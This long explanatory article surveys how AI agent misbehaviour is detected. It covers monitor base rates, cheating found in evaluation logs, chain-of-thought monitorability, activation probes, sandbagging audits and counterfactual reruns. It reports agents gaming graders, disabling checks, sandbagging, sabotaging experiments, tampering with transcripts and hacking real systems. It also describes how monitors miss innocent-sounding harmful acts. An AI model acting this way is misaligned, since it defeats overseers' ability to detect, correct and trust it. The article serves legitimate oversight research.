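Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly. The prior odds are 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratios are 80 and 90, so the final odds are 0.72 to 1, a probability of about 42%. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each alert would need 840 hours for the first monitor's alerts and about 14 hours for those that remain after both checks. However, using both checks misses 28 of the 100 misaligned episodes.

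This calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. The encyclopedia uses the case of Sally Clark, an English mother convicted of murdering her two infant sons, to show how that assumption can fail. An expert put the chance of one natural cot death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. But a shared genetic or environmental cause could make a second death much more likely after a first. A court eventually overturned Clark's conviction.

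Two AI monitors that read the same transcript could easily make the same mistakes. If the second repeats half of the first's false alarms, only about 1.4% of the alerts raised by both are real. A second check that uses different evidence, such as a rerun, is better than another model reading the same text.

Flags from tested detectors are also correct less often when failures are rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests a detector of failed agent runs on data in which 87% of runs had failed, and at least 97% of its flags are correct. The detector catches 63% of failures at a 10% false-alarm rate. At those rates, a quarter of its flags would be correct in a deployment where 5% of runs fail, and 6% would be correct where 1% fail.

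*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that ranks a run hijacked by an attacker above a normal one 88% of the time. When 2% of runs are hijacked, it raises about twelve false alerts for each real one. The share of alerts that are real also depends on the innocent runs. At the same 2% rate, it is 11.7% if all the innocent runs are easy to recognise and 3.9% if they all resemble attacks. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use without both the base rate and a description of the innocent runs.

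### Screening many episodes and judging one act

An alert with a 0.8% chance of being real is useful for screening, because the flagged episode is about 80 times as likely to be misaligned as an average one. But it is far too weak a basis for a judgment against anyone. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not, which legal probabilists interpret as a probability above 50%. Even two positive checks would fall short, at 42%. Criminal courts require much stronger proof, following Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted.

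Screening usually calls for the opposite balance, because a missed case may do far more harm than a false alarm, which wastes a few minutes of reading. For rare and serious acts, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues recommend minimising missed cases and checking the alerts by hand.

Courts also hesitate to rely on evidence that applies to a whole group. In one thought experiment, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and no one knows which prisoner took no part. A prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people think this isn't enough to convict him. Philosophers disagree about why, and some consider the reluctance to convict a mistake.

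Evidence from other episodes often shows how a model tends to behave without showing what it did in a particular case. If a model faked 31 of 400 earlier speed-ups, its developer has good reason to retrain it, even without knowing whether it faked the speed-up of Ana's function. But Ana's customer, who wants compensation for one wrong charge, needs evidence about that function.

### What reviewers found when they read the logs

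Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of public agent logs and checked their findings against reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes. They group threats to a test result by the inference each one undermines.

| Inference | Threats | Example found in logs |
|---|---|---|
| From score to capability, when the score is too high | Looked-up answers, reward hacking, tampering with the grader | Agents found the test's own dataset online and copied its answers |
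| From score to capability, when the score is too low | Sandbagging, missing tools, grading errors, refusals | Installing missing software packages raised a cybersecurity result by 10% |
| From capability to usefulness | Limited agent software or budgets, recurring obstacles, poor quality beyond correctness | Project maintainers would reject about half of the code fixes that pass SWE-bench, a test of bug fixing |
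| From capability to safe use | Costly actions, broken rules, dangerous reasoning | Agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount |

A log used to investigate these threats needs to include the inputs, execution and outputs described earlier. Kirgis and colleagues also want it to include the initial state of the environment, error messages, the reason the run stopped, and the grader's input, rubric and decision. The grading records matter because a fault in grading can make good behaviour look like failure.

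Their case study is τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent helps simulated airline customers while following a written policy. It measures reliability by pass^5, the chance that an agent gets a task right five times in a row. The researchers read the logs, starting with tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which more capable agents did worse. They found that half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing the faulty tasks raised average pass^5 across 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original figure had understated reliability by nearly half.

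Dropping tasks that agents fail will raise almost any score, so the increase proves little by itself. The documented faults are better evidence that the tasks were broken, and an earlier check by Amazon researchers agreed with the new one on 41 of the 50 tasks. Reliable and unreliable agents both fail a broken task, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the failure can't help distinguish them.

Outcome scores also hid differences between agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but on 13 tasks where the customer pressed for an exception to the policy, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

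*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. People checked each successful case. Agents succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and in 4.8% on CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a particular software vulnerability. On SWE-bench Verified, they succeeded by looking up a solution in 0.1% of logs and by gaming the grader in 0.2%. All these figures are lower bounds, since the tool may have missed cases.

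The following three runs were originally scored as ordinary passes. GPT-5 downloaded an online walkthrough of a puzzle and submitted its answer. o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but it disabled the check instead. GPT-4o was supposed to trigger an infinite loop in a server through a known flaw, but it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader tested only whether the server had stopped responding.

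According to CAISI, failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. In one analysis, every model tried to guess puzzle answers without solving the puzzle, some in most of their attempts, and none succeeded. Other agents edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the scoring system restores those files before grading. In a record of outcomes, these attempts are indistinguishable from honest failures.

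*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes cyber tests in which newer models still tried to cheat, every one of them at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. In one case, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems, but a log of outcomes would have shown only a failed task.

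### Would better outcome measures be enough?

A sceptic could reply that these tests are badly designed and should be fixed. This is a strong objection. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends hidden tests, restricted internet access and restoring any files that affect the score. A hidden test can have a very large likelihood ratio. In the invented example, the lookup table passed 0 of 12 new tests, whereas a genuine speed-up should pass nearly all. When reward hacking is defined by the agent's acts, better outcome measures may well catch most cases with less work than reading transcripts.

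Fixes that close loopholes in a test have two weaknesses. First, designers can't foresee every shortcut, as Kirgis and colleagues argue, and several of CAISI's fixes exist only because someone read the transcripts and found the loophole. Second, a fix can hide the agent's attempt to cheat. If evaluators restore the test files before scoring, an agent that edits them fails where it used to pass. The score is more accurate, but it no longer shows any sign of the attempt. The developer would want to know about it, because the same agent might later work in a system where nobody restores the files.

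Evaluators need to know how an agent got its result because they use tests to predict what it will do elsewhere, and a shortcut that worked once may fail or do harm under slightly different conditions. Some people hold that only the result matters, which seems right for a customer who needs one result and can check it fully.

### Is "misaligned" too vague to score?

The calculations above treat every episode as either misaligned or not, but real episodes are rarely so clear. For *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that predict unethical behaviour, people rated agents' runs on a scale from 0 to 5. Their average agreement was 0.469, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

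Disagreement on this scale matters more when misbehaviour is rare. If reviewers wrongly label 0.1% of the ordinary episodes in the earlier example as misaligned, they create about 1,000 false cases alongside 100 real ones. Nobody could then distinguish a monitor's false-alarm rate of 1% from a slightly different one, let alone estimate how common misalignment is. The 42% figure illustrates the arithmetic, but a real measurement is unlikely to be that precise.

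One approach is to score an agent's actions instead of its aims. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden, which does not necessarily imply that the agent intended to deceive. This approach requires clear rules. CAISI's earlier instructions for CVE-Bench left out the requirement that agents use the named vulnerability. After CAISI rewrote its unclear rules, its review tool produced fewer false alarms.

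Defining misalignment by an agent's acts still leaves out its purpose. Reviewers can recover part of that purpose by treating "misaligned" as shorthand for predictions about behaviour, such as that the agent will copy the new answers if the tests change, or that its score will rise if high scores are no longer penalised. People who disagree about what an agent "wanted" can still agree on whether these predictions came true, but they have to run the agent again to find out.

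## Experiments on reasoning traces and internal activations

Rerunning an agent takes time and isn't always possible, so it matters how much a reviewer can learn from the original run. Besides acting, an agent usually writes out its reasoning, and its model computes internal activations for every token. Researchers measure what reasoning and activations add by giving monitors different data from the run and comparing what they detect.

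### Why an agent would write down that it is cheating

In an early comparison, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues prompted a weaker language model to read the reasoning of a stronger one that exploited flaws in its reward during training. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues cite this and similar work in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) as evidence that misbehaving models often write out their plan explicitly, in phrases such as "Let's hack". A monitor that reads the reasoning can therefore catch misbehaviour more effectively than one that is given only the actions.

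According to Korbak and colleagues, a model would write this down because of how developers train reasoning models. The reward depends on the final answer, so the reasoning affects the reward only by making the answer better or worse. Training therefore discourages answers that look dishonest without directly discouraging reasoning that looks dishonest.

Some tasks are also too hard for a model to do without writing out intermediate steps. A transformer, the design used in nearly all leading models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it as text and reads that text. So any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the reasoning trace at some point.

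Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to reason in writing from its propensity to do so when it doesn't have to. A model probably needs written reasoning to plan a long, covert cyberattack, but probably not to copy twelve shipping charges into a table. If Ana's agent wrote down its plan, it likely did so out of habit, and a later model without that habit could build the same table without writing down any reasoning.

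Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, people may not be able to read it. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), from Google DeepMind's alignment team, points out that the necessity argument shows only that the text must contain the relevant information. In practice, models learn to write from human text and mostly keep using ordinary language when they reason.

### Measuring what reasoning reveals

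Guan and colleagues proposed a standard set of measurements in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). As *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes the method, a monitor reads a model's reasoning and some context about the task, but not the final answer, and tries to predict something about the model's behaviour. The tests come in three types:

- An intervention test changes the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and asks whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change influenced the answer.
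- A process test asks whether the reasoning contains the steps needed to solve the task, such as the lemmas that lead to a proof.
- An outcome-property test asks whether the reasoning predicts some property of the final response.

The main metric combines two rates. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly leaves alone. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula:

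g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

A monitor with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because its specificity is zero, and one that flags episodes at random half the time scores 0.25. But the metric doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, so the first monitor in the earlier example of a million episodes would score 0.79, even though fewer than 1% of its alerts flagged actual misbehaviour.

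Another problem with intervention tests is that a model that gives the hinted answer might have given the same answer without the hint, in which case the monitor is right not to attribute the answer to the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) calls an outcome intervention-caused only if it would not have occurred without the intervention. Nobody can observe this in a single run, so researchers estimate it from many runs. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) calculates the minimum share of hinted answers that the hint must have caused, then divides the monitor's detection rate by that share.

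For example, suppose a hint raises the frequency of one answer from 20% to 80%. At least 75% of the runs that give this answer (60 of every 80) do so because of the hint. A monitor that flags 60% of the runs that give this answer scores 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. On this formula alone, a monitor that flagged every run would get a perfect score, a fault that g-mean² avoids.

Chance differences between samples can also look like the effect of an intervention. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model, describes sampling 30 responses with each intervention and 30 without. If the true frequency of an answer is 50%, a sample of 30 will put it below 40% or above 60% about one time in five. Researchers who keep only the problems where an intervention seemed to work will therefore keep some where it did nothing. To avoid this, the Beam developers use one set of responses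 to choose the problems and another to score the monitor. A company that searches its own logs for suspicious differences would need to take the same precaution.

### What a monitor can catch from actions alone

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, tested how well monitors can detect scheming without seeing the agent's reasoning. Their monitors are language models that read user messages, tool calls and tool outputs, which is roughly what a good accountability log contains. The researchers removed the reasoning because it may be unfaithful, hard to read, or missing in future models.

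Leading models rarely scheme unprompted, so the researchers induced it. They ran GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on tasks in five software environments, and in some runs they also gave the agent a secret and clearly harmful side task. In one environment, an agent asked to modify a model's code might also be told to disable the logging that overseers rely on. Automatic checks determined whether the agent had completed the side task. The test set contained 7,500 runs, half with a completed side task and half without any. The monitors never saw the secret instructions.

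Each monitor wrote an analysis and gave a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Storf and colleagues calculated each monitor's partial AUROC, which here is the average share of scheming runs it caught as its false-alarm rate went from zero to 20%. A perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.1. The researchers used synthetic transcripts to choose the best of 15 prompts and three models, and the resulting monitors scored 0.853 and 0.866 on the real runs.

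A record of actions is therefore useful for detecting scheming, at least of this blatant kind. Successful monitors often detected needlessly complicated code, suspicious special cases, or a mismatch between what the agent told the user and what it did with its tools. Monitors tended to fail when the agent gave an innocent-sounding account of a harmful act.

The format of the monitor's answer greatly affected its performance. In a separate comparison, a monitor that could only answer yes or no scored about 0.27. Averaging five such answers raised the score to 0.495, and using a single rating from 1 to 10 raised it to 0.905. A log that records only whether an alert fired would lose the gradation that produced the higher scores.

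Scores stopped improving early. Rewriting the prompts by hand, optimising them automatically and fine-tuning an open model mostly gave no further gain. A monitor tuned on 1,000 runs from the test environments themselves did no better, scoring 0.81. One explanation is that some scheming runs may look innocent in their actions and, as described earlier, no reader can extract information a record doesn't contain. Storf and colleagues also consider flaws in their training data and in prompting as a method, but their experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

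Storf and colleagues compared monitors with and without access to the agent's reasoning. Access helped when the agent revealed the side task in its reasoning but its tool calls showed no evidence of it. They still prefer to base monitoring on actions and treat reasoning as a useful supplement where it is available and trustworthy.

Real monitoring would be harder than this test. Reward hacking is usually milder than the side tasks in the experiment. The researchers also dropped about 49% of the runs with a side task because the agent didn't complete it, and they couldn't reliably tell an agent that tried and failed from one that ignored the instruction. A false-alarm rate of 20%, the upper end of their range, would produce about 200,000 false alerts in a million mostly innocent episodes.

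### When the reasoning omits the reason

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what led the model to act as it did. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways that monitoring the trace can fail, all of which Ana's agent can illustrate. The trace might cover only how to make the calculation faster and omit the lookup table. It might mention the table in a shorthand that no reader can follow. Or it might contain a clear statement of the plan that the monitor still fails to flag, which is the only one of the three failures that a better monitor fixes.

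*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a capable language model to grade a trace for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether the trace includes the reasoning behind the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* also checks whether the answer depends on the written reasoning.

One of Storf and colleagues' synthetic transcripts shows that a scheming agent's reasoning can look innocent. The agent has to score two models on a safety test with 1,250 questions. It removes 58 duplicates, keeping the version labelled as easier each time, which makes both models look safer. In its reasoning, the agent describes this as ordinary data cleaning, and it tells the user about the change. A reader can be sure that the agent meant to inflate the scores only because the researchers had asked a model to write a transcript of scheming.

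Models can also learn to reason this way without anyone intending it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training open models on tasks they could cheat on. In some runs, the researchers added a standard penalty that keeps a model's output close to what it would have written before training. Those runs produced models that cheated while their reasoning described solving the problem honestly. A plausible explanation is that the penalty preserved how the original model wrote but not how it solved problems.

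An agent's reasoning is sometimes revealing even when the agent does nothing wrong. OpenAI has published an excerpt of reasoning from a model that had been told not to use code. The model considered using it anyway, considered whether anyone could find out, concluded that reviewers would see the tool call, and obeyed. An accountability log would show perfect compliance, but a safety researcher would want to know that the compliance depended on the model expecting someone to check.

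Anthropic researchers who investigate misbehaviour in AI models read the models' reasoning with caution because it may not be faithful. They compare it with what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, and what happened in similar runs. They want to know whether the model missed the harm or recognised it and went ahead, because the two call for different safeguards. Von Arx and Deng of METR were more optimistic, arguing in 2025 that reasoning may be highly informative despite being unfaithful. This is compatible with caution, since a trace can omit much of what drove an act and still contain the evidence a monitor needs.

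### Google's training error

The clearest evidence that training can drive misbehaviour out of the reasoning without removing it comes from an accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the reasoning a Google model wrote. To estimate the effect, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

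| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have indicated that reward hacking fell by more than half, but the solutions indicated that it rose by about a quarter. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled during training. The reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end of training, so it had become much less reliable but was still of some use.

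Google also did a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the decline, rather than further training in general. However, this is one small run, and the 26% rise is in features that tend to accompany reward hacking, not in confirmed hacks.

Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The episode is also relevant to logging. Silent hacks are by definition missing from the reasoning, so the reviewers needed the solutions to find them.

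### The 2025 warning and what came after it

Korbak and colleagues had warned of this kind of failure in a July 2025 paper signed by more than forty researchers, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They described the readability of reasoning as an opportunity that may be fragile, and recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

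Their first concern was that more training on outcomes alone could make reasoning drift away from legible English, because nothing in the reward favours readable text. The evidence since then is mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* argues that training on problems with checkable answers can improve monitorability as a side effect. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that developers can also train for it deliberately, with gains whether or not a model's reasoning had deteriorated. It cautions that nobody yet knows how well the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion.

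Korbak and colleagues also worried about direct training on the reasoning, and Google's accident supports that concern. They were worried about indirect pressure too. The same weights produce a model's reasoning and its answers, so training the answers to look good may make the reasoning look good too. Even a developer who uses a monitor only to find and fix tasks that allow cheating may, over many training runs, end up selecting for models whose cheating the monitor doesn't notice.

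Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, extends the concern to training in which no grader evaluates the reasoning. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent earns a reward of 1 if it breaks a safety rule to finish a task and an average of 0.2 if it respects the rule. If a monitor catches 10% of violations and the penalty for each is 5, breaking the rule earns an average of 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. This is more than 0.2, so training favours breaking the rule. At a 20% detection rate the average would fall to 0, and training would favour respecting the rule until the agent became better at avoiding the monitor. Baum argues that such incentives can lead a model to treat a safety rule as an obstacle instead of as evidence of what people want. He argues on similar grounds that training can favour motivated reasoning, which is reasoning skewed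 towards a convenient conclusion, even when the reward doesn't evaluate the reasoning. The argument is theoretical, and how often real training meets its conditions is an open question.

Some experimental architectures carry out long chains of reasoning in their internal states. These could remove the need for written reasoning, which would leave less for a monitor to read. Ordinary models are also getting better at solving problems without written reasoning, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* says this already casts doubt on the future of reading traces. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that developers who want to rely on such monitoring must first establish which dangerous things a model can do without written reasoning.

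Researchers also test whether models can control their reasoning traces when they have a reason to, by asking them to include, avoid or restyle something in the trace. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro still had the strongest control of any current model in October 2026, and nobody had noticed this when it was released because the relevant test didn't exist yet. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compares this control with monitorability across 12 models and finds that the relationship depends on the type of control and the type of monitoring test. The ability to control reasoning is not evidence that a model uses it to hide anything, but it makes a trace that shows no wrongdoing weaker evidence that the agent did nothing wrong.

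### How an activation probe works

When a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text. Researchers often build one by the following steps:

1. They collect runs with the behaviour they want to detect and similar runs without it.
2. They record the activations at a chosen layer and average them separately for the two groups.
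3. They subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction w in the space of activations.
4. They score a new activation h by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results, written h · w.
5. They set a threshold using normal runs, for instance at the score that only 10% of them exceed.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If runs with reward hacking average (3, 5) and honest runs average (1, 4), the direction is the difference between them, (2, 1). A new activation of (3, 4) scores 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. The honest average scores 6 and the hacking average 11, so the new run looks much more like hacking. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same, and it takes far less compute than having a second language model read the transcript.

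Agents complicate this because they work over many steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, look for attacks in which someone splits a harmful job into steps that each seem acceptable. They measure how far each new message or tool result moves the activations along the chosen direction and add up the movements:

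A_t = Σ r_i = (h_{t+1} − h_0) · u

Here r_i is the movement caused by one piece of context, h_0 is the activation before the run starts, h_{t+1} is the activation after the latest step, and u is the direction. When the movements are added, the intermediate activations cancel, so the total is how far the activation has moved along u since the start of the run. The step with the largest r_i is the most likely source of the problem.

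At first this worked badly, because normal work also moves the activations, and over a long run these small movements can add up to more than a single harmful one. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the parts of the direction along which normal runs typically drift and vary. Those parts reflected ordinary features of tool use, such as how far the run had progressed, whether the text came from a user or a tool, and which tool it was.

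On a test with harmful instructions hidden in otherwise normal runs, the correction raised the share of attacks caught from 7–40%, depending on the model, to 60–85%, without false alarms. On another test, where every turn advances the attack, the corrected probe caught every attack, but its false-alarm rate averaged 12%. The method added 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step.

These results show that a probe can track a slowly developing problem across an episode. But they come from six fairly small open models, and the danger in each case came from a user or a planted instruction. A model that misbehaves on its own might produce a different signal.

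### Probes for reward hacking

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to a problem much closer to Ana's. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, ran three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common tests for agents. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and test.

These rates are far higher than most others in the literature, probably in part because Goodfire's definition is broader. Its examples include copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem independently, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. Gomez's 23.6% covers only hard-coded answers and altered tests.

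The researchers built the probes from simple synthetic examples of code, using the difference between averages described above to set the direction. The probes worked well on data other than those examples, and they caught reward hacking that monitors reading the reasoning had missed. This is the most direct evidence that activations can add information to a transcript, because both kinds of monitor were used on the same models at work.

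To check whether the direction represents something like cheating, the researchers looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One of the top passages describes computers that manufacturers design to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Another describes an AI system that hid information in an image to cheat at its task later. Neither passage resembles the code examples, so the direction seems to represent a general idea of gaming a measure.

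It is less clear whether this means that models "know" they are reward hacking. A model that reads about cheating would also activate the direction, so an agent reviewing another agent's suspicious code could plausibly set off the probe. Hacking was also very common in these tests. If it is rarer in ordinary use, a larger share of the probe's alerts would be false there.

### Turning activations into text

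A probe detects only the property its designers chose. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder is more open-ended. Anthropic trained its model Claude to translate its own activations into readable text, so a reviewer can look for concerns that nobody anticipated. Anthropic also describes an internal workspace in language models that holds content missing from the output, which is another reason not to treat written reasoning as complete.

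The translation can be wrong, and a fluent sentence may persuade a reader more than a number would. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They may still be good enough for screening episodes, where more mistakes are acceptable than in a finding against a particular company or employee.

### What a log has to keep

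Each source of evidence needs different fields, and some of them have to be in place before anyone suspects a problem.

| Source of evidence | What it adds | What the log must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Overt scheming, and hacks that the reasoning never mentions | Full tool arguments and outputs, the delivered work, and what the agent told the user |
| Reasoning trace | Plans that leave no sign in the actions, and the reasons for obeying a rule | The unedited text, in order with the actions, and whether any grader in training could see such text |
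| Activation probe | Some reward hacking that readers of the reasoning miss | The score at each step, with the versions of the model and probe and the threshold |
| Text made from activations | Leads that nobody designed a probe to find | The generated text and the version of the tool, with the activations or the means to recompute them |

Logs rarely include the training history in the second row, but Google's accident shows why they should. If a grader penalised hacking terms in a model's reasoning during training, a trace with no sign of hacking is weaker evidence that the model didn't hack than the same trace from a model trained without the penalty. A company that rents a model would have to get this information from the developer.

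A log can hold probe scores instead of the activations themselves, which take up far more space. But researchers can't apply a better probe to old scores, so they would need to recompute the activations. The log should therefore keep the exact sequence of tokens, because changing or leaving out text, as in a cleaned-up transcript, changes the activations that follow.

A log should also keep the monitor's full score rather than only a yes or no, given how much Storf and colleagues gained from a ten-point scale. It should include the monitor's model and prompt too, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a rise in alerts came from the agents or from a new version of the monitor.

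Protecting logs from alteration matters for detection as well as for accountability. Goodfire reports that models involved in a July 2026 hacking incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts. An agent should therefore be unable to edit the log of its own episode.

Unlike a model's developer, a customer who rents the model often can't see its full reasoning, let alone its activations. The Beam developers chose GLM-5.3-Flash as a comparison partly because it exposes its whole chain of thought. Companies that use closed models may have to rely on action monitors like those Storf and colleagues tested, and ask the model's developer to examine the reasoning and activations.

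However, wider access to reasoning traces could make them less useful. Korbak and colleagues considered recommending that developers show reasoning to users, who could then report problems, but decided not to take a position. Once outsiders can read the reasoning, a developer has legal and reputational reasons to train the model to produce reasoning that looks safe.

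## Experiments that change one condition and rerun the agent

An agent's written reasoning may leave out what drove its behavior, but a reviewer can test a stated reason with a counterfactual probe, which means rerunning an episode, or part of one, with one condition changed. For example, if an agent says it attacked a computer because it thought the computer was part of an exercise, the reviewer can tell it that the computer is real and see whether it still attacks.

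### How a counterfactual probe works

Suppose Ana wants to know whether her coding agent builds lookup tables because it expects nobody to try the function on other orders. She could find out as follows:

1. She picks a moment in the original episode, such as just before the agent opened the test file, and restores everything as it was then: the project files, the text the agent had received, the model version and its settings.
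2. She changes one thing, in this case by adding a sentence to the instructions: a colleague will try the function on 500 other orders.
3. She lets the agent continue many times from the changed state, and equally often from the unchanged one.
4. She counts the lookup tables in each group and compares the rates.

Ana could just as well change an incentive, or the identity of whoever the agent's actions affect.

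The unchanged group matters because models choose their words partly at random, so the original episode is only one of many ways the run could have gone. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, the model realised partway through that its target was real and stopped at once. When Anthropic reran it from points in that transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the continuations, so the restraint recorded in the original log may have been luck.

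The starting point also affects what a probe measures. If Ana restarts the agent after it has written the table, she learns whether it will abandon a plan, but not whether it would have formed the plan.

A difference between the groups shows that the added sentence affected behaviour, but not why. The agent may have acted to avoid being caught, or the sentence may have reminded it that the function should work for every order. Ana could distinguish these explanations by adding a third group that gets the reminder without any mention of the colleague.

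### How many reruns are enough

For two rates p₁ and p₂, a standard approximation for the number of runs needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To tell a rate of 80% from one of 60%, Ana needs 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 runs per condition. Telling 80% from 70% takes about 290 runs per condition, and telling 5% from 1% takes roughly the same number.

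In the invented record of Ana's episode, the agent copied the new answers in 8 of 10 reruns, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. This is enough evidence to show that the first time was not a fluke, but far too little to show that a new instruction has helped.

Samples in published experiments are often not much larger. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times in a simulated AI laboratory where the agent had objected to an experiment. They consider 20 runs enough to show that a behaviour recurs, but not enough to rank models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it wrote that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. Confirming a difference that small would take more than 550 runs in each group. Even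 then, the comparison would not be a counterfactual probe, because the experimenters didn't control which runs included the suspicion.

### Looking for sandbagging

Sandbagging is a difference in performance between two conditions, so changing one condition and rerunning the agent works well for detecting it when the tester can guess the incentive. *Propensities Please*, for example, added or removed a note about dangerous capabilities. But a model might underperform in response to something the tester hasn't thought of and so can't remove. For such cases, some researchers change the model instead of the prompt.

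In 2024, Tice and colleagues tested models for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by adding random noise to their weights. Noise normally lowers a model's score, but some amounts raised the scores of models that were sandbagging, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the underlying ability. The tester doesn't need to know what triggers the sandbagging but does need access to the weights. A model whose score only falls may still be sandbagging, since the noise may destroy the ability first.

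In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a harder test, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team trained five models, some of which hid part of their ability, and a blue team tried to work out which ones. The blue team could not do so reliably:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Studying the model's answers from outside | Failed when the red team's models imitated a weaker model well |
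| Activation probes | More promising, but other behaviours that the red team had trained in could mislead them |
| Prompts meant to draw out full ability | Unreliable |
| Further training on correct answers | Recovered the sandbaggers' full performance, even with a single correct demonstration |

The last method also raised the scores of some honest models, so a higher score alone does not prove that a model was deliberately underperforming. A developer who only needs to know a model's maximum ability can still train it on a few correct answers and measure again.

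These models were also trained to sandbag, so the results may not carry over to a model that started underperforming on its own.

### The July 2026 incident

The fullest use of probes to investigate a harmful act followed an accident at AISI. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, according to its technical report, as quoted on Simon Willison's blog.

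In its challenge, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards, because AISI wanted to measure everything the model could do. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI had not instructed the models to avoid the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July.

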